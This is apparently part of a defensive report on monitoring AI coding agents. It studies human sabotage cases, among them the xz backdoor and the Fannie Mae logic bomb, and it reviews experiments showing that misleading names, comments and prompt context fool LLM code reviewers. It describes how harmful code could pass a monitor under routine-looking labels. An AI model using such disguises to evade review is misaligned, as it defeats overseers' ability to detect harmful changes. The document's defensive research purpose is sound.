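- They sometimes replaced a legitimate program with their own, ran it, and put the original back. Anyone who examined the file later would find the real one, but logs could show a rapid sequence of deleting, creating, running, deleting and creating again.
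- They logged in with several accounts from a single machine, which is uncommon in normal business use.

The file replacement shows why an audit needs records made at the time of the action. By the time an auditor checked the file, its path, signature and hash would all have been correct again.

### What carries over to coding agents

Some of these methods work on agents with little change. Agents run existing tools and install existing packages, which usually have a known-good copy to compare against. For example, the harness can check that a command called `python` starts the interpreter the project installed, not another program with that name. This check doesn't establish what code the interpreter will run.

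Malware checks that start with behaviour carry over better to code written by AI agents than checks that rely on a program's expected name or on earlier samples of it. A monitor can list every outside server that an agent's code contacts and check which part of the stated purpose requires each connection.

Most of an agent's work is new software, and the hashes of those new files won't match any list, whether the files are harmless or harmful. After review, hashes can confirm that the code in use is the code somebody approved. A valid signature on an agent's commit doesn't show that the code is harmless, since SUNBURST also had a valid signature.

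A monitor therefore has to compare the agent's code with the task the user set, which is a much less exact reference than a known-good file. MITRE records malware called `update.py`, but an agent might reasonably give the same name to a script that updates something. Innocent agents will often choose names that would also suit an attacker, so the name alone can't distinguish the two. Incident responders usually find a false name alongside other evidence of a break-in, which makes concealment a likely explanation. A monitor reading an agent's ordinary work has no such reason to assume concealment.

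Agents also have legitimate access. The harness starts their processes, and they work in the project's folders under accounts somebody gave them. The parent process, location and account can therefore all be correct even when the agent does something harmful. An agent is more like a trusted employee than an intruder, because its changes arrive through the normal channels.

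## Insiders and contributors who described harmful changes as routine

Some people who sabotaged software had permission to work on it, while others used a trusted contributor's name or stolen access. Court and project records show how they labelled their changes, what the code did and what exposed it.

### The storage check at Fannie Mae

Rajendrasinh Makwana was a contractor who maintained Unix servers for Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company. FBI agent Jessica Nye set out the case against him in *Criminal Complaint* (2009). The company dismissed him early in the afternoon of 24 October 2008 for changing server settings without his supervisor's authority about two weeks before, but didn't shut off his access until late that evening. In the meantime, he planted a logic bomb, destructive code that waits for a particular date or event.

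Makwana added his code to a script that already had a legitimate label. The script checked the connections between the company's servers and their storage every morning at 9:00. He put his code at the bottom, below about a page of blank lines. On 31 January 2009, it would have blocked monitoring alerts for about an hour, cleared the logs and overwritten the data on some 4,000 servers with zeros. Until then, it would only check the date each morning and stop, so a test run would have shown very little.

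A senior engineer found the code five days after Makwana planted it, by scrolling to the end of the file. Nye writes that this happened "only by chance". If someone had looked at a diff, the discovery would have depended much less on luck, because a diff lists the changed lines wherever they are in a file, and wiping servers is not part of a storage check. After Makwana's earlier mistake, the company had told him not to put scripts on its servers himself, but he still had full control of those servers and could bypass any review. A company can guard against this by regularly comparing the scripts on its servers with the approved copies.

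Engineers used a similar comparison to find out who was responsible. They restored copies of the servers from 21 and 25 October and saw which files had appeared in between. Access logs linked the new files to Makwana's account and laptop. The malicious scripts' unusual names, such as `.x.sh`, also pointed to him because they resembled the names of temporary files on his laptop. The logs, which the logic bomb would have erased, were much better evidence than the names. A jury convicted him in October 2010, and the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Fannie Mae Computer Intruder Sentenced to Over 3 Years in Prison* (2010) reports a sentence of 41 months.

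### Davis Lu's kill switch

Davis Lu, a software developer at a company in Ohio, made much less effort to disguise his code. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* (2025), he began sabotaging the company's systems after a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities. His code made servers crash or hang and deleted colleagues' profile files. He also wrote a "kill switch" that would lock out every user if the company disabled his account. It was triggered on 9 September 2019, when the company told him to hand in his laptop, and affected thousands of users around the world.

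Lu called the kill switch `IsDLEnabledinAD`, short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory". Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing user accounts. He named another program "Hakai", Japanese for "destruction", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code* (2025).

The kill switch's name accurately describes the condition the code checks, but not what the code does if the check fails. Many ordinary programs check whether an account is active, so a reviewer who didn't know what "DL" meant might have seen nothing wrong. The reviewer would have had to trace how a failed check affected everyone else.

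The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Software developer charged with damaging the computer system of a Cleveland company* says a disruption on 4 August 2019 led the company to investigate and find unauthorised code. PC Gamer's *Coder faces 10 years' jailtime for creating a 'kill switch'* reports, citing a court filing, that engineers traced the code to Lu's user ID and to a server that only he could access. The kill switch was on the same server. Prosecutors say only that by 4 August Lu had introduced the code that crashed the servers, so it may have been there for some time.

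Lu had little reason to choose innocent-sounding names if nobody else could open the server, but he did try to hide evidence in other ways. He searched online for ways to hide processes and delete files quickly, and he deleted encrypted data from his laptop on the day he had to return it. An audit that looked only for misleading names would have missed this.

An older study suggests that sabotage commonly comes to light through a failure. In 2005 the US Secret Service and CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, reported on 49 cases of insider sabotage from 1996 to 2002. Most victims detected the attack only after a system showed a noticeable irregularity or became unavailable. Most insiders had received administrator or other privileged access when they were hired, but fewer than half still had authorised access at the time of the attack. Reviewing the changes that current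 staff submit would do little about attackers who no longer have authorised access.

### Typo fixes in PHP

On 28 March 2021, someone added two malicious commits to the source code of PHP, a programming language that many websites use. PHP.Watch's *Update to recent git.php.net incident* (2021) reports that the commits carried the names of Rasmus Lerdorf, who founded the project, and Nikita Popov, one of its main developers, though neither man had made them. According to TechRadar's *Someone just tried to add a security backdoor in the PHP language* (2021), the commit messages described both changes as typo fixes.

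PHP's developers review every change after it enters the project, and they soon found these malicious ones. According to The Cyber Post, Popov undid the commit in Lerdorf's name, the attacker restored it under Popov's name, and a third developer removed it again. Popov announced the incident the next day, so the malicious code was in the project for about a day at most.

The label "typo fix" is easy to test. A typo fix should change a few characters, usually in a comment or a message to the user, and leave the program's behaviour alone. If the diff adds working code, the label is wrong, whoever's name is on it. The famous names might still have discouraged a reviewer from looking.

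The reviewers could tell from the diff that the code was malicious, but not how it had got into the repository. Nikita Popov (2021) at first thought that an attacker had compromised the project's server, not an individual account. Nine days after the attack, he reported that the server accepted changes submitted with a password, as well as through a more secure method he had assumed was the only one. PHP (2021) published extracts from the access logs, which showed that the malicious commits had been submitted with a password. The project had already decided to move its code to GitHub.

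### Commits posing as Dependabot

In July 2023, attackers disguised malicious commits as the work of Dependabot, a GitHub service that checks the outside packages a project depends on and proposes updates when they are out of date or insecure. Its proposals are frequent and usually routine. *Surprise* (2023), by Checkmarx, a company that scans code for security problems, describes the malicious commits, which were found in hundreds of projects. They appeared to come from `dependabot[bot]`, and their message was "fix".

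The commits added an automated job that sent the project's stored passwords and keys to an outside server, and added a line to every JavaScript file to steal passwords that visitors typed into web forms. GitHub's *Hardening repositories against credential theft* (2023) also describes attackers who set a commit's username to Dependabot's so that people would trust the commit.

Sources disagree about how the commits got into the projects. CNCF's *Fake Dependabot commits*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks, describes project maintainers merging them. Checkmarx concluded from speaking to several victims that the attackers added the commits directly, using stolen access tokens (strings that let a program act on a user's account). Checkmarx's account is more convincing because the company examined one victim's access logs. If it is right, many of the owners never had a proposal to review. The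 attack began on 8 July, and Checkmarx's scanners detected the unusual commits on 24 July.

A commit message that says "fix" gives a reviewer almost nothing to check, but the reviewer can check whether the changes fit the supposed author's job. Dependabot updates dependencies, so it should not be editing every JavaScript file in a project. A simple rule could compare the files in each commit with the job of the service that supposedly made it, without anyone interpreting the message. The same rule would suit an AI agent that an organisation uses for one narrow task.

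### The xz backdoor

The attacker behind the backdoor in xz, a compression library that many programs use, spent about two years earning permission to change its code. On some Linux systems, the remote login server loads xz indirectly.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) describes how someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless patch in October 2021 and kept contributing. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that the maintainer, Lasse Collin, was too slow and pressed him to hand over some of the work. Collin replied that xz was an unpaid hobby project and that he had been unwell. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could add changes without Collin's approval. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) therefore treats the case as an attack on the whole development process as well as on the code.

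Jia Tan added the backdoor on 23 February 2024, hidden in binary files that were supposedly for testing. Compression projects need such files, including damaged ones, to check how the software handles bad input. The next day Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 as a downloadable archive with an altered build script, which inserted the backdoor when certain Linux distributions built their packages. The attacker could then have run commands on affected machines without logging in.

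The attacker gave ordinary explanations for these changes and for later ones, and several were specific enough to test:

| Stated purpose | What the change did | A check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Recreate two test files from a fixed random seed, so that others could reproduce them | Installed a revised backdoor | Ask for the program that generates the files, and run it |
| Fix errors reported by Valgrind, a tool that finds memory faults | Drew attention away from the real cause, which was the backdoor | Apply the fix alone and run Valgrind again |
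| Fix the test for Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program can access | Stopped one of the project's build systems from ever enabling Landlock | Build the program on a system with Landlock and see whether it is enabled |
| Publish the source code of version 5.6.0 | Included a build script with a line that wasn't in the standard copy | Compare the archive with the repository, and any extra files with their originals |

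Some of the commit messages were close to true. Fernhout (2024), in *Re: backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma*, lists the test files that Jia Tan uploaded, with the title of each commit. For one of the two files that held the backdoor, the title is "Tests: Update two test files". The commit did update two test files, but the title was misleading because it left out what was in them.

The files may have worked as tests. Freund (2024), who discovered the attack, wrote in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that no test in version 5.6.0 used them. But Collin wrote in a later review on the website of Tukaani, the group of projects that includes xz, that the test script picks up files by pattern, so any new file with a suitable name automatically gets a decompression test. If Collin is right, checking whether a test used each file would have found nothing wrong. Asking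 how each file was made would have been more useful. Similarly, an organisation could require its agents to commit the script that generates a binary file along with the file.

Checking every commit message against its diff would not have revealed the altered build script that triggered the backdoor. In *xz backdoor*, Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), explains that this code was never in the Git repository. It was in the release archive, where its presence wasn't suspicious because such archives often contain extra build files. The archive also carried Jia Tan's genuine signature.

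Freund found the backdoor because he noticed that remote logins were using too much processing power on a test version of the Debian operating system. He had also seen some Valgrind errors. With the backdoored library installed, a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He recorded the processor's activity with the backdoor active and inactive, and looked for where the two recordings diverged. This was difficult because the backdoor stayed inactive in some debugging environments. When he first started the login server by hand, outside the system's usual service manager, the slowdown disappeared.

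He told Debian and other distributions on 28 March and published his findings the next day. The backdoor had been in the project for 34 days and had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux distributions.

### Honest mistakes in the same project

Some people think that careful reviewers could have caught Jia Tan much sooner. A reader on LWN, a Linux news site, listed several warning signs, including mysterious test files and commits that didn't match their messages. The Landlock change is one example. Velvindron (2024), in *Re: backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma*, quotes both the original message, which described the change as making a test more accurate, and Collin's note in the later fix that the altered test "never enabled" Landlock. A single full stop at the start of a line caused the failure. A reviewer could have seen it in the diff, but the change otherwise looked like what the message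 described.

Collin's review gives some idea of how many false alarms this kind of checking might have produced. He went through the project's commits from December 2022 to March 2024 and judged most of them sound, including much of Jia Tan's work. Several sound commits had inaccurate messages. One mentioned the wrong component, another overstated a bug's severity, and a third gave a bug number with a digit missing. Jia Tan had also put one commit in Collin's name, which some people later found suspicious, but Collin had agreed to it because he had written much of the code.

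The attacker also exploited genuine discussions. Collin had mentioned a setting called the dictionary size, and he later realised that this had given Jia Tan a good excuse to update part of the backdoor. A reviewer who looked for a real reason for the update would have found one.

The reader on LWN already knew which commits were malicious. A reviewer in early 2024 would have seen a productive contributor whose messages were sometimes a little wrong, like those of many other programmers. The message that described a file as reproducible would have been a better place to start than the small errors, because anyone could have tested its claim by asking for the generator.

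### Where comparing the message with the diff would have helped

The cases differ a good deal in how much a reviewer could have learned by comparing the label with the changed lines:

| Case | Time before discovery | What exposed it | Would the comparison have worked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae | 5 days | An engineer read to the end of the file | Yes, if someone had compared the live script with the approved one |
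| Davis Lu | Unknown | Servers crashed | Probably not from the kill switch's name alone |
| PHP | About a day | Developers reviewed the change | Yes |
| Fake Dependabot | About two weeks | A security company's scanners | Yes, using the supposed author's job instead of the message |
| xz | 34 days | Slow logins and Valgrind errors | For some commits, but not for the altered build script |

Comparing a change with its label works well when the label is narrow and the reviewer can read everything that changed. The PHP case met both conditions and was discovered most quickly. At Fannie Mae, and probably in the Dependabot attack, the change could take effect before anyone had to look at it, so a better reviewer wouldn't have solved the problem. The owners needed to stop unreviewed changes from going live, or at least get an alert when one did.

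The xz backdoor and Lu's code are stronger arguments for watching systems as they run. In xz, the diff of a binary file was unreadable and the build script was missing from the repository, but anyone could measure the slow logins. A crash or a delay only shows that something is wrong, so Freund still had to work out which component was responsible. He then used the project's commits to show that the problem came from xz itself and not from Debian's version of it.

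Monitoring a running system can also reveal harmful code too late. The Fannie Mae script would have looked normal every morning until the day it destroyed the data. Lu's kill switch locked people out five weeks after the crash that started the investigation. When code has a delayed effect, reviewers have a better chance of catching it in time by reading the changed lines.

### The cases nobody found

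All of these attacks are on record because somebody discovered them. Schneier (2024), in *XZ Utils Backdoor*, doubts that xz was the only attempt of its kind and believes that others have succeeded. He gives no examples, as would be expected if those attacks remain undiscovered. Cox describes xz as apparently the first serious *known* attack of its type on widely used open-source software.

The record over-represents attacks that are easy to find, so it is risky to generalise from it. Suppose there are 100 careless attacks and 100 careful ones, and defenders discover 80 of the careless attacks but only 10 of the careful ones. Someone who studied the record would conclude that about one attack in nine is careful, when the true share is half.

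The xz backdoor might have stayed hidden if its author had made fewer mistakes. Freund investigated because the backdoor was slow and caused Valgrind errors. In late February 2024 a developer proposed a change to another Linux component that would have stopped the login server from loading xz, which would probably have defeated the attack. Cox mentions speculation that the proposal hurried the attacker.

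Court cases are an even more selective sample, because prosecutors need a suspect as well as a crime. Makwana's logs survived because an engineer found the script before it ran. If it had run, the company might have had an obvious disaster and much less evidence of who caused it.

We also can't tell from a record of attacks how suspicious a label is. Attackers described both PHP commits as typo fixes, and Collin's review counts a commit titled as a typo fix among those connected with the xz backdoor. But as with the word "routine" in the earlier example, judging the label also requires looking at its harmless uses, which a record of attacks leaves out.

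Researchers can partly avoid this problem by planting the flaws themselves, because they then know how many a reviewer missed. Researchers at the University of Minnesota tested the Linux kernel's review process with deliberately flawed patches, which they called "hypocrite commits". Kernel developers objected that nobody had asked for their consent.

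## Experiments on misleading names inside code

Planting a flaw can show how often reviewers miss it, but not whether the names around it contributed. To test the effect of names, researchers use behaviour-preserving renaming, in which they change the names in a program without changing what it does. They then compare how well people or models understand each version. Any consistent difference must come from the names.

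### How names guide programmers

In 1983 Ruven Brooks proposed that programmers notice a few telling features of a program, called *beacons*, and form a guess about the whole program from those, rather than building up their understanding line by line. Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck (2002), in *The Roles Beacons Play in Comprehension for Novice and Expert Programmers*, asked 45 programmers how likely it was that single lines of code came from a binary search, a standard way to find an item in a sorted list. The line that contained the function's name, `binarysearch`, got the highest rating. They also gave a higher rating to a line with variables called `low`, `high` and `mid` than to the same calculation with `x`, `y` and `m`.

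In the study by Crosby and her colleagues, more experienced programmers seemed to rely on beacons, while novices hardly distinguished one line from another. Experience may therefore offer little protection against a false name. The study didn't test false beacons, but Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) note in their review of earlier research that misleading beacons can give programmers a false first interpretation.

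In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson (2017) asked nine professional developers to explain six short functions from popular Java libraries, with the function names hidden. Some developers saw the original variable names from the start, while others began with single letters and received the original names in two batches.

The real names helped a lot with three of the functions. For example, developers who had the real names from the start took 2.5 to 8 minutes to understand `reverse`, which reverses part of a list. Those who began with letters instead took 7 to 19 minutes.

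The real variable names in `replaceChars` misled some developers. The function swaps individual characters, for example turning every *a* into *x* and every *b* into *y*, but the names suggested a simpler task, replacing one piece of text with another. Two of the four developers who had the names from the start gave that wrong answer, while everyone who began with letters in place of names got it right. Another function had a variable called `targetSting` (a misspelling of "target string") that held a number. One developer who had the original names gave up on that function and another misunderstood it, while everyone who began with letters explained it correctly.

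Nobody chose these names to deceive. Avidan and Feitelson picked the functions without realising how poor some of the names were, so names this bad are probably not rare. However, each group had only a handful of readers, and the successful group did eventually see the real names. On `replaceChars`, that group always needed only the first batch to reach the right answer. The result fits the explanation that a bad name does most harm when someone reads it before studying the code and then finds it hard to give up their first guess, but it doesn't establish the broader claim that people understand code better without names.

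Misleading names also make it harder to find bugs. Fakhoury and colleagues found that people took longer and succeeded less often when names in the code contradicted its behaviour.

### Two channels

*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) describes code as having two channels. The structural channel is the program's operations and their order, which determine what the program does. The naming channel conveys what the program is for. A model that fully understood the structure could predict the program's output equally well whatever the names were.

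The experiment used four renaming schemes. GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick read 96 programs from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, and predicted each program's output for a given input. The last column averages the four models' scores.

| Names in the program | Example | GPT-4o correct | Average correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 82.9% | 90.4% |
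| Neutral placeholders | `var1`, `var2` | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Characters that look alike | A long row of ones and letter *l*s | 68.7% | 76.3% |
| Terms from an unrelated field | `glucagon_d6` | 72.1% | 81.1% |
| Misleading | A function that adds numbers, named `compute_max` | 82.3% | 87.2% |

Every scheme lowered the average score, but misleading names lowered it least, possibly because working out an output mostly requires keeping the variables apart, and ordinary words are easier to keep apart than numbered placeholders. The low scores for look-alike names fit this explanation. The paper also reports a larger fall on LiveCodeBench, from 85.4% to 71.2%, in a preliminary experiment, but doesn't name the model.

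Some of the lost accuracy had probably come from memorisation rather than understanding. When the researchers changed the inputs, the models sometimes gave the answer for the old input, presumably because they had memorised it from the published problem. GPT-4o did this on 13 LiveCodeBench programs with the original names but on only 2 with misleading names, so the familiar names seem to have helped it recall the answer.

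Names mattered much more when the models had to say what a program was for. GPT-4o's summaries of Python classes (groups of related functions) scored 87.3 out of 100 with the original names and 58.7 after the renaming. DeepSeek V3 had the smallest drop, from 87.7 to 76.7. In one example, GPT-4o recognised a Minesweeper game with the original names. After the renaming, it gave a line-by-line description of updates to a grid and never mentioned a game.

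On the contest programs, the scores for GPT-4o's summaries fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. The variable names in those programs held little information to lose, since they were typically about two characters long, compared with about eight in the classes. GPT-4o also graded all the summaries, including its own, so small differences between models may not mean much.

These results matter for any monitor that summarises a change for a human reviewer, because a good part of the summary may come from the names the agent chose, even though it looks like an independent assessment of the code.

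### Whether answers follow the false name

A model might score lower because unfamiliar names confuse it in general, or because it believes what the false names suggest. To separate these possibilities, Shen and colleagues gave a function the names from an unrelated one. They then showed a model descriptions of both functions and asked which matched the code, so guessing would be right half the time.

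| Model | Original names | Neutral names | False names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Apart from GPT-3.5-turbo, the models did almost exactly as well with neutral names as with the originals, so unfamiliar names weren't the problem. With false names, they chose the description that fitted the names rather than the code about a quarter of the time.

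In another test, Shen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the start of a function that measures how far numbers lie from their average. The model finished it correctly when the function had its original name or a neutral one. When the function was called `even_odd_count`, the model wrote code to count even and odd numbers, although the line above had calculated an average. This is a single example, but it shows that a false name can affect a model that writes code as well as one that reviews it. An agent that extends a badly named function might add code that matches the name.

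Renaming only the function lowered the quality of summaries more than renaming one of its inputs or internal variables did, even though the function's name usually appears just once. A reviewer with little time could reasonably start by checking function names.

The researchers also tried to make models less dependent on names. They showed some models examples of renamed code with correct answers, and told them to replace the names with neutral ones before answering. This improved several scores on falsely named code, but none matched the model's score with the original names.

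Retraining smaller models on neutrally named code had a similar result. One model, CodeT5, improved from 11.7 to 15.0 at summarising falsely named code, on a scale that measures how many words its summaries share with a reference. Its score on code with the original names fell from 22.6 to 20.9.

Misleading names had much less influence when the surrounding code made the answer clear. The researchers selected 317 variables whose type, such as number or text, followed from nearby operations. They changed only the variable's name, either to a placeholder or to a name that suggested a different type. For GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy changed by at most about three percentage points, and GPT-4o-mini did slightly better with the misleading names than with the originals.

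If this holds for other questions, a monitor should be harder to mislead when it is asked something specific, such as which files a function deletes, than when it is asked what the function is for. But the experiment tested only types, and most were simple.

### Reasoning models and newer models

Shen and colleagues published their results in September 2026, but the models in their table all date from 2024 or earlier. Models have since become much better at working through code, and there is some evidence that this makes them rely less on names.

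*CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) first tested 17 models that had to predict a program's output immediately. Replacing names in the code with neutral placeholders lowered accuracy on LiveCodeBench by 8.2 percentage points on average, and by 16.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average drop was only 2.4 points on another set of programs, whose functions already had the uninformative name `f`.

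They then tested three models that generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer: o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Combining neutral names with convoluted conditions and useless extra code lowered the accuracy of the 17 other models by 13 to 16 points on average. The reasoning models lost at most 1.8 points, but produced 1.5 to 2.4 times as much reasoning. The experiment shows that these models could manage without helpful names, but not that they could resist false ones. Some misleading comments affected o3-mini much more than this combination did.

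In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) tested false names on reasoning models, but only small ones. These models predicted outputs clearly less accurately with misleading names than with meaningless ones. A seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 predicted 63.8% of outputs correctly with the original names, 64.2% with meaningless names and 51.8% with misleading names. The corresponding figures for the smaller SmolLM3-3B were 45.0%, 44.0% and 34.2%.

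The paper compares the models with 50 computer science students who had done the same tasks in an earlier study. The students as a whole scored 40.5% with the original names and 38.0% with misleading ones. The most experienced students improved with misleading names, from 40.5% to 55.6%, perhaps because they stopped trusting the names and traced the code. None of the models showed this improvement. The students' gain is weak evidence, since the percentages are consistent with as few as 27 answers from that group on the misleading version, and even the most experienced students were undergraduates.

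On tasks that a model got wrong both with meaningless names and with misleading ones, the misleading names raised its confidence about as often as they lowered it. A monitor therefore won't reliably seem unsure when a name has misled it.

In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, the newest model in any of these experiments, on two programs. The model corrected the wrong names in every test when the code was readable. But when it had to reconstruct readable code from a deliberately scrambled version, it kept wrong names in every run with the standard instructions. On one program, 15 of 17 reconstructions with wrong names also had comments that described the operations correctly. Telling the model to verify the names failed in all 12 attempts, but asking it to write a fresh implementation removed most of the errors.

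This was a small study by one author, who judged the comments himself. Still, an auditor who uses a model to make scrambled code readable should treat the recovered names as claims by whoever wrote the original, and look more closely at any name that disagrees with the comment next to it.

None of these experiments included a model from the second half of 2026. Current frontier models are probably harder to mislead with a false name in readable code than GPT-4o-mini was, since the reasoning models coped well and Opus 4.6 reliably corrected names. This extrapolation may not apply to monitors. An organisation that checks every action may choose a small, fast model to save money, and the small models in these experiments were easy to mislead.

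### Replacing names with neutral placeholders

If false names can mislead a reader, an obvious check is to take them away. A reviewer or an automated tool could do this as follows:

1. Copy the code and replace the names it defines with placeholders, using the same placeholder for the same thing throughout. Remove the comments as well.
2. Leave the names of outside libraries alone, along with any names that other tools look for, such as test functions that begin with `test`. Changing these could break the program.
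3. Run the project's tests on the copy to check that it still behaves the same way.
4. Ask a model that hasn't seen the original names what the code does, and compare its answer with the original label.

Here is the earlier `compute_max` function after the first step:

```python
def func0(var0):
    var1 = 0
    for var2 in var0:
        var1 = var1 + var2
    return var1
```

Nothing in this version suggests a maximum. A reader sees only the running total, so the mismatch with the original name becomes obvious.

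The best support for this check comes from the experiment with two descriptions. GPT-4o-mini was right 76.1% of the time with false names and 99.0% with neutral ones, so removing the false names restored nearly all the lost accuracy. But the wrong description belonged to an unrelated function, which made the choice easy. A function that formats dates and also uploads customer records would still look mostly like a date formatter with neutral names, and a short summary might leave out the upload. The check is better suited to names that are completely wrong than to names that are true but incomplete.

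The check also works much less well as a yes-or-no question. Shen and colleagues showed models a single description and asked whether it matched the code. GPT-4o-mini wrongly rejected 23% of the correct descriptions when the code had its original names, and 41% when the names were neutral. In the earlier example, false alarms far outnumbered real cases even at a 2% false alarm rate, so a check that rejects 41% of accurate descriptions would be useless on its own. Newer models may do better, but anyone using the check this way should first measure its false alarm rate on ordinary code.

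Leaving the names in also caused errors when the names were false. GPT-4o-mini rejected 61% of the correct descriptions, and Llama 3 accepted 18% of the wrong ones, though it had accepted none with the original names. A monitor that looks for mismatches would miss one each time it accepted a wrong description.

The neutral copy mainly slows human reviewers down. Besides the delays that Avidan and Feitelson measured, *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* reports that 88 Java developers found errors in a program's logic about 14% faster with descriptive names than with shorter, less descriptive ones. The names made no such difference for syntax errors, which developers can find without understanding what the code is for. It therefore makes sense to give people the original code and keep the neutral copy for automated checks, or for the few functions where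 a mistake would be most serious.

Replacing names with neutral ones can also remove evidence, because a strange name can be a clue to who wrote the code and why. A neutral copy of Davis Lu's programs, for instance, would have lost the names he chose. An auditor therefore needs to keep the original version.

The library names that stay in the copy are often the most useful for finding harmful behaviour. A function that deletes a file usually does so by calling a standard library, and whoever wrote the change didn't choose that library's names. When Shen and colleagues also hid outside names, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at matching descriptions to code fell from 79.3% to 75.5%. But the name of a package from an unknown author may be as unreliable as any other label.

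Shen and colleagues advise checking a model's conclusions independently when a mistake would have serious consequences, but they don't recommend neutral names as a general safeguard. Running the code is one independent check, since its output doesn't depend on the names.

Renaming is more useful as a test of the monitor itself. An organisation can take a sample of its own code, make copies with neutral and false names, and ask the monitor whether each version is dangerous. *TREAT* (2025), a framework for evaluating code models, does something similar with the altered programs from *CodeCrash*. The organisation doesn't need to know in advance which programs are harmful, because all the copies of a program behave identically. If the monitor calls one copy dangerous and another safe, it must be wrong about at least one.

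## Experiments on comments, author names and descriptions

Researchers can test comments, author names and pull request descriptions much as they test names in code, by changing the text and leaving the working code alone. Two large experiments from 2026 seem to disagree. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) concludes that false comments hardly matter when a model looks for security flaws. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) concludes that information about the author, the task and earlier checks sways every model tested.

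### False comments on short programs

Thornton wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known security flaw. He then made several versions of each program, changing only the comments. Eight models looked for the flaws, in 9,366 evaluations. The main comparison was between the version with no comments and a version with false comments meant to make the flaw look safe.

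Without comments, the five commercial models found 89 to 96% of the flaws and the three open-source models found 53 to 72%. With false comments, the change in the share of flaws that a model missed ranged from a decrease of 5 percentage points to an increase of 4. None of the changes was statistically significant (all p > 0.21).

The p-values come from the programs on which a model changed its answer. With false comments, DeepSeek Chat found five flaws that it had missed before and missed one that it had found. If the comments had no effect, each of these six changes would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of a split at least as uneven as five to one would then be 14/64, so p is about 0.22. This was the most uneven of the eight results, and its direction was the opposite of what a deceptive author would want.

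This result doesn't rule out a small effect. Even five changes in the harmful direction and none in the other would have given p = 0.063, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The averages also hide many changes in individual answers. Llama 3.3 stopped finding 12 flaws and started finding 11 others, so its score barely moved although 23 of its 100 answers changed. Thornton ran each combination only once, so it is hard to know how many of those answers would have changed on a second run of the same version.

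A bigger gap in the design is that every program contained a flaw and Thornton didn't count false alarms. He scored an answer as correct if it contained a keyword for the right type of flaw, so a model that listed every possible problem would have done very well.

### Four defences, and the case against removing comments

Thornton also tried four ways of protecting the reviewer, in another 4,646 evaluations. One was to give the model findings from static-analysis tools, which search code for risky patterns without running it. He presented the findings as hints to verify, with the line number and the suspected type of flaw.

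| Defence | Flaws detected | Recovered, out of 57 earlier misses |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all comments | 93.2% | 17 |
| Review with and without comments, and combine the findings | 96.1% | 20 |
| Supply static-analysis findings as hints | 96.9% | 27 |
| Warn the model about suspicious comments | 95.1% | 0 |

The hints worked best, and Thornton recommends adopting them first. But he had already confirmed that static-analysis tools could find every flaw in his set, so a hint often gave the model most of the answer. Real projects contain flaws that these tools miss, and the hints can't help with those. Combining two reviews also combines their false alarms.

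Thornton advises against removing comments because doing so lowered the weaker models' detection rates. DeepSeek Chat's rate fell from 93% to 89% and Perplexity's Sonar Pro lost one point, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 improved by three to four points. This is weak evidence. DeepSeek also scored 89% on the programs that never had comments, so its four-point loss is the same five-to-one difference that Thornton's test found non-significant.

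*LLMs as Validators for Cross-Chain Bridges* (2026), a study of software that moves assets between blockchains, provides better evidence that comments help. Keeping the original comments raised the share of correct diagnoses from 24% to 60%. Most of the gain came in cases where the comments revealed which security check was missing, so the models may have copied the answer instead of working it out from the code. Removing comments probably hinders reviewers most when the programmer is honest, because an honest programmer might well leave such a comment and someone concealing the flaw wouldn't.

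### Authors, tasks and earlier verdicts

Shahriar and colleagues left the code alone, comments included, and changed what the prompt told the model about it. Their eight models reviewed 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions from real projects, along with the fixed version of each, and more than 2,200 vulnerable functions in Java and Python. Each function came with a reassuring context or an alarming one:

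| What varied | Reassuring version | Alarming version | Average susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Experienced | New or inexperienced | 18.4% |
| Task | Confirm that the code is safe, or avoid false alarms | Find violations, or avoid missing a flaw | 33.2% |
| Earlier verdict | Safe, or passed | Vulnerable, or did not pass | 23.5% |

Susceptibility here is the gap between the two contexts as a share of what the model finds with a neutral prompt:

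susceptibility = |*R*(alarming) − *R*(reassuring)| / *R*(neutral)

*R* is recall, the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags. Suppose a model flags 60% of them with a neutral prompt, 65% in the alarming context and 50% in the reassuring one. Its susceptibility is (65 − 50)/60, or 25%, although the reassuring context lowered recall by only ten points. So the figure of 33.2% doesn't mean that a reassuring context makes models miss a third of all flaws. The formula also doesn't show the direction of the change, and some models reacted the opposite way. GPT-5.2, for example, flagged fewer functions after an explicit verdict of "vulnerable".

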